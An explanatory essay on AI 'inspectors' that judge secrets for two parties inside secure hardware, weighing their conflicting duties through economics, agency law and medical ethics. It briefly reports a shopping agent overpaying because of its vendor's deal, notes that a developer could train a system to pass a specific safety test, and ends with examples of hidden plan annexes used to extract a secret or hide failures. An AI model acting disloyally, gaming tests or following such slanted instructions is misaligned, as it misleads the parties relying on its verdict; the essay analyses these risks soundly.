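# Dual loyalty in an AI inspector that serves both the party disclosing a secret and the party judging it

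## Why a buyer and a seller would share one AI inspector

An AI inspector is an AI model that examines secret material for two parties, reports a short verdict and keeps nothing afterwards. The discloser is the party whose secret the model examines, and the receiver is the party that relies on the verdict. When the secret is for sale, they are the seller and the buyer. The seller needs the inspector to keep the secret, and the buyer needs it to judge well. An agent that owes duties to two parties whose interests conflict in this way has a dual loyalty. AI inspectors are a recent proposal for solving an old problem in economics.

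### The paradox of selling a secret

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic statement of this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He observed that the value of information to a purchaser "is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for free. A buyer who has seen a formula can't give it back the way he could return a car after a test drive.

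*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces the paradox with the case of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. To claim the public reward, Harrison had to show officials his marine chronometer, which left him with nothing to withhold when they kept changing the conditions for payment. He waited forty years, until George III stepped in.

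Arrow expected buyers who cannot inspect a piece of information to guess its value from the average value of similar information in the past. According to *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), holders of better-than-average secrets then refuse the average price and leave, which lowers the average and leads buyers to offer even less.

Patent law partly solves this problem. A patent lets an inventor exclude others from using an invention, but the inventor has to publish the invention to get it, and competitors can then design around it. Arrow also doubted that patents could cover every use of a discovery. Suppose someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Anyone who uses the metal for that property uses the discovery, and so does a rival who then tests chemically related metals. Patent law would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to make all of them pay.

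A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) avoids publication, but the seller can enforce it only after a breach. The seller must notice the misuse, prove it and sue, and Stephenson and colleagues point out that noticing it means monitoring every possible use of the information. A buyer who signs takes on legal liability for something it has not seen. Stephenson and colleagues cite a study of 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, in which many investments never happened because the entrepreneur feared imitation.

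### What an AI offers that a human expert cannot

If the seller showed the secret to a neutral expert instead, the expert would remember it afterward, and everyone would again be relying on an NDA, which the expert would also have to sign.

An AI model differs from a human inspector in some mundane ways. Anyone with the model's file can copy it, so the buyer and the seller can each test an exact duplicate before they trust it. They can also confine it to a machine with one narrow output channel, which is hard to do to a consultant. When it has finished, they can reset it to the state it was in before it read anything. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), a Google paper, argues more generally that a capable model can act as a trusted third party, provided that its surroundings constrain what goes in and out and that it retains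 nothing between tasks.

Cryptography has its own tools for computing on secrets, but they are a poor fit for judging whether a secret is worth buying. Zero-knowledge proofs establish a statement without revealing the data behind it. According to *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), they work for precise algebraic claims but poorly for loose ones such as "this code implements the system in the paper". The claim "this method is worth more than the asking price" is even less precise. Running a language model entirely under encryption would avoid this limitation, but it would take hundreds of seconds per token (roughly a word), according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

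So the proposals lean on ordinary models in special hardware, and three pieces of technology matter.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and test. Both parties can try it on their own machines, with secrets whose value they already know, and then require that the same file run in the session. They cannot do this with a closed model that a company serves over the internet, and using one would mean sending the secret to that company. Rowstron's prototype can run a small open-weight model on the protected machine or call an outside frontier model, which reasons better but exposes some of the data to its provider. Rowstron concedes that calling an outside model is a large compromise, though often a necessary one for now.

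A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. Outside software can reach a program inside only through fixed interfaces, and the hardware encrypts the program's memory and guards it against tampering. TEEs now extend to the graphics processors that large models need, and Schlegel and Sun cite a benchmark on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the slowdown was at most 7%. The protection is imperfect, and researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by indirect routes such as the timing of memory caches.

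Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code is running in a TEE. The party doing the checking sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and sends back

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is a signing key locked inside the hardware. The checking party verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the one it expected. The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. All this identifies the code and goes no further. A checker who does not know what code the hash stands for learns only that something ran as written, a limit that the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) spells out.

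### An inspection session

Rowstron built a working system that checks whether the code behind a scientific paper does what the paper describes, and tested it on 21 papers, treating their public code as private. A sale would work in much the same way.

1. The parties agree the terms. Both approve a signed plan, which fixes the model, the prompts, the code, and what may go in and come out. In Rowstron's system the discloser also signs a ticket that caps the number of questions the receiver may ask (40, for instance) and the number of times the inspector may go back to the files for each question (50).

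2. The seller loads the secret. The inspector starts up inside the TEE, both sides check the attestation, and only then does the seller open the material to it. Rowstron's discloser hashes every file in advance and signs the list. If a file later fails to match, the inspector aborts, so the discloser cannot slip in a better version halfway through.

3. The inspector judges. It reads the material and works through the buyer's question. Rowstron's version can list, open and search the files, much as a human reviewer would, and the receiver sees none of its reasoning.

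4. The inspector releases the verdict, which means everything that the plan allows it to send out. In the prototype this is a single word per question: true, false, unsure or error. A hard-coded filter blocks anything else, explanations included. Stephenson and colleagues, who give each side its own agent inside the TEE, attach the sale itself to this step: if both agents accept, the environment releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together.

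5. The session ends with erasure, the destruction of everything the inspector saw. Rowstron's inspector has no long-term memory. A full log of its reasoning does survive, but under encryption that only the discloser can open, in case of a later dispute.

### A commitment to forget

Erasure is the step with no human counterpart, and Schlegel and Sun use game theory to work out what it adds. Games normally assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. A player's knowledge at any moment is represented by an information set, a group of situations the player cannot tell apart. Learning something splits that group into smaller ones. Schlegel and Sun add a hypothetical pill, X, that permanently makes a player's information sets coarser, so the player can no longer tell apart some situations they could before. Taking the pill doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs.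 The other players can see that the player has taken it, which is necessary for it to be a commitment rather than just a promise.

Their example is a spy who wants to sell a list of agents to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary and reads the list. If it likes the list, the spy keeps the money. If not, the KGB gets its money back only after taking X, which makes it forget the list. The KGB therefore gains nothing by pretending to dislike a good list, and for suitable payoffs the sale goes through in equilibrium.

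In the story, the KGB could still arrest a few people before swallowing the pill and forgetting. Forgetting protects a seller only if the inspector cannot act on the information or pass it on in the meantime. This is hard to ensure with a human reader. Confining software in a TEE is meant to prevent both, which is why the proposals always pair forgetting with confinement.

### The Information Bazaar

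*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether models can do the judging. The test took place in a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, which sold passages from 725 research papers about language models. Each buyer agent had a budget and a question from a pool of 110. It posted a request, and vendor agents replied with quotes containing the full text of a passage and its price. Ranking software narrowed the quotes to three, and a language model read those and decided which to buy. The agent kept what it bought, used it to write an answer or ask follow-up questions, and immediately forgot the rest.

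The simulation had no trusted execution environment (TEE). The marketplace simply made the inspecting agent forget, so the experiment is about judgement and provides little evidence about secrecy. That agent also worked for the buyer alone, and its forgetting was the vendors' only protection.

To measure the value of inspection, Rahaman and colleagues offered each model three passages: a "gold" passage known to answer the question and two others that were only relevant. In one condition the model could read the passages, and in the other it saw only the paper and section titles. The table shows how each kind of decision changed when the model could read the passages.

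| What the model bought | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold passage alone | +17.24% | +4.79% | +18.34% |
| The gold passage and at least one other | +1.38% | +3.83% | −13.06% |
| Other passages, without the gold one | −14.75% | −3.45% | −6.65% |
| Nothing | −6.90% | −6.71% | +3.63% |

All three models moved towards the right passage, though GPT-3.5 moved only slightly. The experiments are small (the price tests used 30 questions), and it is unclear from the paper whether the changes are in percentage points.

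Better purchases also led to better answers. Llama 2 agents answered questions with and without inspection, and GPT-4 judged which answer was better for the same money spent. It tended to rate the answers with inspection higher, most clearly at higher spending. Without inspection, answer quality levelled off after about 50 credits, when a typical passage cost about 10. Two people re-judged 50 of GPT-4's comparisons and agreed with it about as often as with each other. The ranking software also needed the text of the passages, so the no-inspection runs did not use it, and some of the gain may come from the ranking rather than the language model's judgement.

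The paper's appendix also offers a proof that inspection can never leave the buyer worse off, but the proof assumes that seeing an item's content never makes it less desirable. That assumption weakens the result, because a buyer trying to avoid duds inspects items mainly to find out whether they are less desirable than they seemed.

The models turned out to be odd shoppers in several respects:

- Offered two paraphrases of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 tended to buy both, unless the prompt made it first simulate a debate between a thorough character and a thrifty one. When one paraphrase cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both made more mistakes.
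- The researchers varied the price of the gold passage from 0 to 80 credits while the alternatives stayed at 10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the alternatives as the price rose, as one would hope. Llama 2 shied away from the gold passage when it was cheap, perhaps treating a low price as a sign of low quality.
- Order mattered. Across all six orderings of three passages, on 10 questions, Llama 2 favoured the last passage, GPT-3.5 was biased against the first, and GPT-4 leaned slightly against the last.

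Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still show these biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mock shopping page. All three favoured the top row, and telling a model to ignore position made little difference. When the price gap was small, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time.

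An inspector that gives a yes or no on a single secret can't favour the top row of a list, but it does read material that the seller wrote, and wording also sways these models. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) added one promotional sentence to a product's description, then raised the product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six such sentences, the model chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price rise needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Their reference model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so it is unclear how strongly this affects the best current models.

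### A method on sale for 4 million

An example shows the value of an inspector. A firm offers to sell a secret manufacturing method for 4 million. The buyer does not know how much the method will be worth to it, but has a fair idea of how likely each possible value is.

| Value to the buyer | Probability | Gain or loss at a price of 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.3 | +6 million |
| 2 million | 0.5 | −2 million |
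| Nothing | 0.2 | −4 million |

Buying without inspection gives, on average, 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 0, so the buyer does no better than by not buying.

If an inspector reads the method and correctly tells the buyer whether it is worth more than 4 million to them, the buyer pays only after a yes, and its average gain becomes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 million. All of the improvement comes from purchases the buyer no longer makes. This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the inspector is never wrong and costs nothing.

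A seller with a good method has its own reason to agree. At this price, a buyer who can't see the method is nearly indifferent, so a little suspicion can stop the sale. If the buyer puts the chance of a 10-million method at 0.25 and the chance of a 2-million one at 0.55, the expected value falls to 3.6 million, below the 4-million price, and it doesn't buy. A seller who does hold the 10-million method then loses a sale that an honest yes from the inspector would have saved. A seller with a worthless method would much prefer no inspection. Showing the method directly to the buyer would also settle the question, but the buyer could then use it without paying the 4 million.

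The inspector has to read the method itself to answer the question, so the agent that earns the buyer 1.8 million also holds the seller's secret.

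## What the inspector owes each side, and where the duties collide

The law sets out in some detail what brokers, auctioneers and estate agents owe the people they act for. The California Department of Real Estate gives a typical list, which includes loyalty, confidentiality, care, fair dealing and full disclosure of all material facts. An agent with one client can meet the duties of confidentiality and full disclosure together, by keeping the client's secrets from outsiders and telling the client everything. When the agent also represents the other side of the sale, each client is an outsider to the other, and the agent owes the buyer facts it has promised the seller to keep secret.

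An AI inspector is software, and no court can punish it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without applying human rules directly to programs. Under that reading, the inspector's duties are demands on the people who build it and approve its signed plan.

### Two sets of duties

The inspector owes the receiver competence and diligence. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, the legal scholar Deborah DeMott says human agents must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and those who claim special skill must show that skill. For an inspector, this means reading all of the material and not just the seller's summary, checking the test data against the seller's claims, and answering "unsure" when it is unsure.

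The inspector also owes the receiver candour, and a judgement of what the secret is worth in the receiver's own circumstances. A manufacturing method might be worth 10 million to a receiver with suitable furnaces and nothing to one without them. To judge this, the inspector needs to know about the receiver's equipment, costs and plans, so the receiver has secrets in the session too.

The inspector owes it to the discloser to keep the material secret, use it only for the judgement, and erase it afterwards. The limit on use covers misuse that doesn't directly reveal the secret, such as drawing on a disclosed method to help a later customer or keeping it as training data. DeMott notes that a human agent's duty of confidentiality continues after the job ends, while the duty not to compete normally stops. Confidentiality has to continue because the agent still remembers the secret. For the inspector,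 a single act of erasure replaces this open-ended duty.

The inspector owes both sides fair dealing. It should apply the same standard whoever benefits, and accept no secret payments or favors. Fair dealing also gives the seller some claim to accuracy, since the seller loses a sale if the inspector carelessly rejects a method worth 10 million.

The company that supplies the inspector's software is usually a third interested party. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an AI shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. They call this the agentic loyalty problem. An inspector with the same fault could be disloyal to both of its clients at once.

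### The buyer asks why the answer is no

The 4-million method discussed earlier had a 0.3 chance of being worth 10 million to the buyer, a 0.5 chance of being worth 2 million and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing. The inspector reports that it is not worth the price, and the buyer wants to know why.

An inspector loyal only to the buyer would explain its answer in full, so the buyer could catch a mistake in the reasoning or make a lower offer. After a no without an explanation, the buyer knows only that the method is worth either 2 million or nothing, and the buyer's best estimate of its value is 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 million. If the seller then drops the price to 1.5 million, the buyer should still refuse. If the inspector had also said that the method was worth 2 million, the buyer would have bought it and gained half a million.

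An inspector loyal only to the seller would normally give no reasons, because reasons can reveal part of the secret. "The catalyst fails above 300 degrees" tells the buyer that there is a catalyst and roughly how hot the process runs. Rowstron's prototype protects the discloser by blocking all explanations. But withholding reasons hurts some sellers as well as buyers. The owner of the 2-million method loses the sale at 1.5 million, and would have preferred a slightly longer verdict.

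### A defect that gives away the method

Now suppose the method works but uses a solvent that corrodes the pipes in the buyer's factory. The inspector owes it to the buyer to name the solvent, but the solvent is the secret it must keep for the seller.

Courts have faulted human agents who keep quiet about defects. *Importance of Disclosure in Dual Agency Underlined*, an article by the law firm Greenberg Glusker, describes a property sale in which agents of one broker represented both sides. The court found that the seller's agent had breached his duty to the buyer by not passing on everything he knew about the floor area. He had advised other potential buyers to have a specialist check it, but did not give this buyer even that advice.

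DeMott describes a man who hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent was also selling the horse for its owner, and withheld the horse's history from the buyer. When the horse proved untrainable, the agent argued that the buyer could not claim to have relied on what the agent told him, because the law generally treats a client as knowing what the agent knows. The court rejected this argument.

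Reporting a defect in a secret method may give away the secret being sold, because the two may be the same fact. A broker doesn't have this problem when stating a house's floor area, since the buyer doesn't get the house by learning its size.

The inspector can partly solve this by including the defect in its valuation. If new pipes cost 3 million, a method otherwise worth 10 million is worth 7 million to this buyer, so the inspector still answers yes at a price of 4 million. But the buyer then owns a method that will corrode its pipes, and the inspector that knew this is gone. A signed plan could provide for a sealed warning that the buyer receives with the method after paying, so that it learns of the defect before first use and nothing is revealed before the sale. The warning would come too late, however, if the inspector had underestimated the defect and the buyer would not have paid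 had it known the full extent.

### The buyer's highest price

To judge the method's price, the inspector may work out that the method is worth 10 million to the buyer. An inspector loyal to the seller would tell the seller this and suggest asking for 9 million. An inspector loyal to the buyer would keep the figure from the seller, and would tell the buyer about any memo in the seller's files that showed an urgent need for cash.

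California has a rule for estate agents who face the same problem. According to the California Association of Realtors' *Dual Agency Disclosure Guide*, an agent for both sides needs express consent to tell the buyer that the seller would accept less, or to tell the seller that the buyer would pay more. Since 2019 the rule has also covered facts about either party's finances, motivations or bargaining position that could affect the price. Each side loses some help that its own agent would have given, and the kind of help is the same for both.

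The inspector's duties are harder to reconcile when the seller offers the method to several buyers. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses *Rivkin v. Century 21*, a New York case about buyers' agents. The court held that an individual who bids for several clients on the same property breaches a duty to each of them, unless each has given informed consent. Nobody can negotiate the best price for all of them. Two people at the same firm may bid for rival clients, unless the firm has agreed otherwise. It is unclear whether two copies of one model are more like a single agent or two colleagues. Like a colleague, each copy starts without any memory of the other's session, but the copies share every habit of judgement.

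### An idea the buyer already has

The buyer's engineers may have sketched the same method without testing it. An inspector loyal to the buyer would report that the buyer already has the idea and shouldn't pay 4 million for it. But the buyer would then learn, without paying, that the method works, which is the main result of the seller's years of work.

An inspector loyal to the seller would therefore say nothing about the match. A yes at 4 million would be false if the seller's test results are worth only 1 million to this buyer, though the inspector might be tempted to say yes because the results have some value. A bare no is the least bad answer, because the buyer can't tell from it whether the method duplicated the buyer's sketch or didn't work.

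If the buyer later develops its own sketch, the seller may suspect that the inspector leaked, and there is no inspector left to question. To be able to show what it already had, the buyer can record dated hashes of its research files before the session, much as Rowstron's discloser does with the files it submits.

### Danger and lawbreaking

Finally, the files may show that the method illegally releases a toxic gas and that the seller has falsified its emissions records. Full loyalty to the buyer requires the inspector to warn it, since it could inherit the liability, but full loyalty to the seller requires the inspector to tell no one. The people who live near the factory are not party to the session.

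Under agency law, an agent has to follow instructions only if they are lawful. Riedl and Desai likewise state that a principal's authority never overrides the law. So the inspector shouldn't help with the fraud, but this leaves open whether it should report the fraud, and to whom.

If the plan has the inspector raise an alarm when it suspects wrongdoing, an honest seller has to worry that it will mistake an unusual but legal process for a crime, and nobody will be able to ask it afterwards what it saw. If the plan has no alarm, a dishonest seller can use the inspector's expertise knowing it will never report them. The inspector could also stop without giving a verdict, but a buyer who knew the plan would infer that it suspected a crime.

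### People who already work for two sides

The term "dual loyalty" is well established in medical ethics, where it describes doctors and nurses who have duties to both a patient and a state, an army or an employer. An international working group set up by Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town drew up the guidelines in *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (2002). South Africa had recent experience of the problem. According to *Human rights education in patient care*, the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission drew attention to health workers who routinely violated consent and confidentiality under apartheid while simply "doing their jobs".

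*Whose side are you on?*, an article on military medicine, gives the example of certifying a soldier "fit to fight". This resembles an inspector's verdict because the doctor examines someone in confidence and then sends a few words to an organisation with power over them.

The Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001) proposes, as the starting point for such guidelines, that no health professional should put the state's wishes above a patient's interests where this would violate the patient's human rights. This rule ranks the two loyalties, but a sale has no such ranking because neither the buyer nor the seller has a patient's claim to come first.

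An independent medical examiner is a doctor whom an insurer or employer asks to assess someone, for example to establish whether an injured worker can lift heavy loads. The doctor handles the conflicting duties by limiting the role and telling the person at the start who will read the report and that no treatment will follow. Some American courts have nevertheless made an exception for danger, requiring these doctors to tell the person about a serious illness they discover.

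An escrow holder keeps the buyer's money and the seller's documents, and hands them over when both have met the written conditions. The escrow holder can serve both because the job requires very little judgement. DeMott notes that some courts allow an agent to perform "ministerial acts" for a second principal, meaning acts that involve no judgement, discretion or skill. Releasing the payment or erasing the files in a session might qualify, but deciding what a secret is worth doesn't.

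A jointly appointed valuer uses judgement for both sides. Two partners splitting up a business may agree to accept one accountant's figure, often without reasons, since reasons would give the loser something to argue about. But both partners usually know the business already and want a single binding price, whereas an inspector reports what a secret is worth to one party, who is not allowed to see it.

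The closest match to the inspector is probably the clean team in a merger. Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other before their deal closes, so they give sensitive data such as prices and customer lists to a small group of outside advisers, or staff who don't work in sales. The group reports totals and conclusions, which lawyers check first. If the merger fails, members may have to stay away from certain jobs for a while, a crude substitute for erasing what they learned. A clean team has an easier job than an inspector in one respect, because both companies usually want the deal to go through.

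### The law on an agent with two principals

American agency law has rules for people in this position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the relevant ones. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by a private body of lawyers. It is not a statute, but courts often rely on it, and DeMott was the Reporter for this one. Five provisions matter here:

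- Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with its principal on behalf of an adverse party. Acting for both sides of a sale is a breach by default.
- Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use or communicate a principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's.
- Section 8.06(1) lets a principal consent to what would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose all material facts, and the consent must cover a specific act or a specified type of act.
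- Section 8.06(2) covers an agent for both sides of a transaction. The agent must deal fairly and in good faith with each principal, tell each about the other, and tell each every fact that would reasonably affect its judgement. It need not disclose facts that the principal already knows or has made clear it does not want to know.
- Section 8.11(2), as DeMott describes it, limits the general duty to inform a principal to facts that the agent can pass on without violating a superior duty to someone else.

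No fact would affect the buyer's judgement more than the method itself. Section 8.06(2) therefore requires the inspector to reveal the method, which section 8.05 forbids.

Section 8.11 seems to resolve the conflict, but only if the duty of secrecy is the superior one. In Britain, the Privy Council has treated it as superior for estate agents who act for competing sellers. isurv's *Kelly v Cooper* describes how a seller claimed damages because his agents had not told him something they had learned from another client. He lost because agents in that business must be free to act for competitors and cannot be bound to tell one client another's confidences. Those clients were rivals, however. When an agent acts for both sides of a single sale, section 8.06(2) has its own disclosure rule, which contains no exception for a superior duty.

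The Restatement lets the buyer waive information in advance by stating that it does not want to know. Without this provision, consent would raise Arrow's paradox again, because the buyer could not give fully informed consent to the inspector keeping a fact from it unless someone first told it the fact.

The waiver has to come before the session. Neely, writing for the British Columbia Real Estate Association, describes a case in which an agent had acted for both sides of a sale without the sellers knowing the facts. The trial judge reasoned that such an agent was "really a mediator" who had to keep the buyer's confidences, and that the sellers would have accepted the offer anyway. The Court of Appeal reversed and denied the agent his commission. It held that an agent in breach may not try to prove that the sale would have gone through if the client had known. According to DeMott, what counts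 in American law is likewise whether the client actually consented.

### Agreeing to a smaller job

DeMott distinguishes consent to disloyalty from an agreement that limits what the agent takes on. Consent has to be specific and informed, but such an agreement can be quite general, and it can hold even if one party has not disclosed everything relevant.

Her examples come from art auctions. In *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman*, an auction house was selling a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau. A collector had doubts, so the house agreed, without telling the owners, that he could return the painting if an expert later rejected the attribution. The collector won the auction, an expert rejected the attribution, and the painting came back with a damaged reputation. But the owners' contract gave the house sole discretion to cancel a sale that might expose it to liability. The court held that this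 discretion also covered the side deal, so the house had no duty to disclose it.

An inspector can use the same device more openly. Under a suitable plan, it agrees only to answer one question correctly and to say nothing else. It never agrees to advise the buyer, and refusing to explain its answer is part of the job. This changes what each side can reasonably expect, and therefore what counts as a betrayal.

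Such a waiver has limits. DeMott notes that a contract cannot disclaim an agent's duties of loyalty and keep the rest of the agency relationship. Consent to one kind of disloyalty does not extend to another, so a buyer who gives up explanations has not agreed to a biased verdict. If the buyer is a company, its directors' own duties also limit how much they can choose not to know.

Even if the law allowed software to be an agent, such an inspector might not be anyone's agent. A principal must be able to give an agent new instructions, but under a signed plan neither side can do this alone once the session has started. The inspector would look more like the jointly appointed valuer, whose duties come from the contract.

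The usual penalties for disloyalty don't work on an AI inspector, whatever it is called. A disloyal human agent may have to give up a commission, hand over profits or pay damages. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives and enforcement will be effective on AI agents. An inspector that ceases to exist after each job is an extreme case, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company.

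### Dividing the duties by subject

The inspector owes the receiver loyalty about value and the discloser loyalty about information, but these loyalties can still conflict. Human dual agents work with a similar division. Michigan Realtors' *Divided Loyalties* explains that they must keep each client's confidences but disclose any important fact that isn't confidential, even when the other client would prefer them not to. This leaves a lot to disclose in a house sale but little in the sale of a secret, where nearly everything is confidential.

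The five collisions show how far the division gets.

| Collision | Does dividing the duties settle it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer asks why | Only if the buyer gives up reasons, which concern value and also contain information |
| A defect that gives away the method | No, because one fact belongs to both subjects |
| The buyer's highest price | Yes, if the inspector also owes the buyer secrecy |
| An idea the buyer already has | No, because a judgement about value can itself confirm that the idea works |
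| Danger or lawbreaking | No, because it affects people outside the session |

Dividing the duties by subject fully settles only the question of price, and even there it needs an extra duty. The division is still useful as a rule of priority. Where a fact belongs to both subjects, the parties can agree that secrecy limits how much the inspector says but not how accurate it must be. The inspector may then protect the solvent by leaving it out, but not by overstating what the method is worth. The parties still have to put this rule into instructions that a model will follow, and they have to deal with danger separately.

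### When the secret is an AI system

The same arrangement could be used to check whether an AI system is safe. The developer would be the discloser, and the secret would be the system's internals, such as its parameters, training methods and safeguards. The receiver might be a regulator or a company that wants to use the system. The developer wants the system to pass, and there may be no price to negotiate.

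In a sale, the buyer bears the loss from a mistaken yes, so the buyer has good reason to insist on an accurate inspector. When a safety verdict is mistaken, much of the harm may fall on others. Suppose a company expects to earn 10 million from using a system. If the system is unsafe, it will cause 1 billion in harm, of which the company will bear 2%, or 20 million. The company comes out ahead on average as long as the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Counting everyone's losses, the limit is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. An inspector perfectly loyal to this company would therefore pass a system with a 30% chance of being unsafe. The figures are invented, but they show why the inspector should not be asked for a judgement "in the receiver's own circumstances" here.

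The conflicts between the inspector's duties change as well. A developer that learns why its system failed can fix the fault, or it can train the system to pass that particular test. The receiver's most valuable secret is now the test itself, rather than the highest price it would pay. Naming a defect becomes riskier for everyone, because attackers can use a description of how to switch off a system's safeguards. Keeping the defect secret then protects the public too, at least until the developer has repaired it. If the receiver is a rival developer, even a pass may confirm that an approach it was considering works.

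A safety inspection is about danger, which is the exceptional case in a sale. The developer and the receiver can agree to do without explanations when only their own money is at risk, but they can't agree to that on behalf of the people the system might harm. The medical rule is a better model here than the commercial ones because it recognises an interest that the other parties may not bargain away. The plan would have to name an outside body that hears about any serious danger, and the developer would have to accept this before the inspector opens any files.

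## Who writes the inspector's instructions

If the buyer alone wrote the inspector's prompt, the buyer could ask for the recipe. If the seller alone wrote it, the seller could ask whether the method has any merit, and the answer would be yes for almost any method. The main proposal is therefore for both sides to approve the same instructions.

### One text for both sides

The basic scheme, called a trusted capable model environment, comes from Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, a Google paper that proposes models as trusted third parties. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and the limits on inputs and outputs. In the paper's simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a whole number, and the model is prompted to compare them and can output only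 "first" or "second".

In mathematical terms, n parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to compute

y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

for a function F that they have agreed in advance. The result is correct if y really is the output of F, and private if nobody learns anything about another party's data beyond what y gives away. For the 4-million method, x₁ is the seller's files, x₂ is the buyer's costs and equipment, and y is a yes or a no. Cryptography would need an exact formula for F. Here F is a sentence of English, and the model decides how to apply it.

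Shumailov and colleagues also describe a regulator who wants to know whether a business keeps its promises about customer data, such as never storing passwords unencrypted. The business doesn't want to show anyone its systems. The two agree on a model and a prompt and build both into the system. The model can read the company's code but can't change anything, and it can only answer YES or NO. The prompt tells it to answer YES only if the company stores private user data "in a way that would endanger the customer in case of compromise". If the answer is YES, both sides are told. Otherwise, the regulator leaves the business alone.

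Neither side can add wording that the other hasn't seen, but they could still disagree about what "endanger" means. Suppose the company scrambles its passwords with an outdated method that a skilled attacker could reverse. The regulator would probably call that dangerous and the company would not, yet both could sign the prompt, each expecting the model to agree with it.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that their scheme's correctness rests on heuristic assumptions about the model, whereas cryptography offers proofs. They think this is partly unavoidable. Nobody can translate a loosely worded request into an exact function, so nobody can prove that the model computed the right function.

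Another experiment tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a question that has an exact answer. For each of a thousand random graphs, with 5 to 25 points and lines between some of them, the model had to judge whether a proposed colouring gave every pair of linked points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of all the correct ones, so an inspector with that record would turn away most sellers of good methods.

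Gemini 1.5 Flash is long out of date, and the prompt may also have contributed to its errors. The prompt numbers the three colours 1 to 3, but its example also uses a 0, so a model that followed the numbering strictly might have rejected valid colourings. Specialists contradicted themselves in a prompt of a few lines, so a buyer and a seller could do the same when writing the inspector's instructions.

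The same model did better at writing code to check a colouring than at checking one itself. This suggests that code should do the exact work and the model should handle the parts that need judgement.

### A plan made of steps

An open-source prototype from 2026 divides the work this way and runs inside a real TEE. Its plan is a graph of inputs, steps and outputs, with arrows showing which data goes where. Each step is either a piece of Python code or a call to a named open-weight model with a fixed prompt. Both parties sign every step and the connections between steps. They can then use attestation to confirm that the plan they signed is the one running.

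The connections matter as much as the prompts, because a model that writes directly to the buyer can reveal anything it has read unless the plan puts a hard-coded filter like Rowstron's between them.

The parties negotiate a plan much as they would a contract. One side drafts it, the other edits it, and they keep revising until both will sign. The prototype's builders expect this to take real effort and think the main thing missing is good software for it, something like a shared document editor for plans.

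The hard part of writing a prompt is predicting how the model will apply it to files you haven't seen. "Is the method worth more than 4 million to the buyer?" is a sensible question, but if the prompt asks whether the method could be worth that much, a model could answer yes for nearly any method that isn't plainly useless. The parties can catch some of these problems by testing each draft on made-up methods whose value they already know.

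Negotiating can also give things away. If the seller strikes out a question about solvents, the buyer learns that solvents matter.

### When the buyer's criteria are secret

So far each side can read the whole plan. The buyer often can't allow that, because the inspector needs to know the buyer's costs, volumes and equipment, and a seller who saw them could work out the most the buyer would pay.

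One way round this is to split the plan into three parts:

- A public part, which both sides read and sign. It contains the question, the model, the steps and the permitted outputs.
- The buyer's private annex, which only the inspector reads. It contains the buyer's figures.
- The seller's private annex, which again only the inspector reads. It might list customers and suppliers whose names must never leave the session. The buyer can't see this list, since it would reveal the very names that it protects.

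Each side signs a hash of the other's annex, so neither annex can change afterwards. But this means each side approves instructions it can't read.

Suppose the buyer suspects that the seller's method depends on adding a trace of vanadium to the catalyst. It writes in its annex, "Treat the method as worth 10 million if the catalyst contains vanadium, and as worth nothing otherwise." The public question is the same and the inspector still answers yes or no, but the valuation is now a test for one technique. If the answer is yes, the buyer learns that the catalyst contains vanadium, and it can decline to buy and send its own chemists to work on vanadium catalysts.

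The seller can also misuse its annex to hide failures with instructions that sound harmless. For example, it could write "Ignore the tests on the old furnace, which we have replaced" when the method failed on that furnace.

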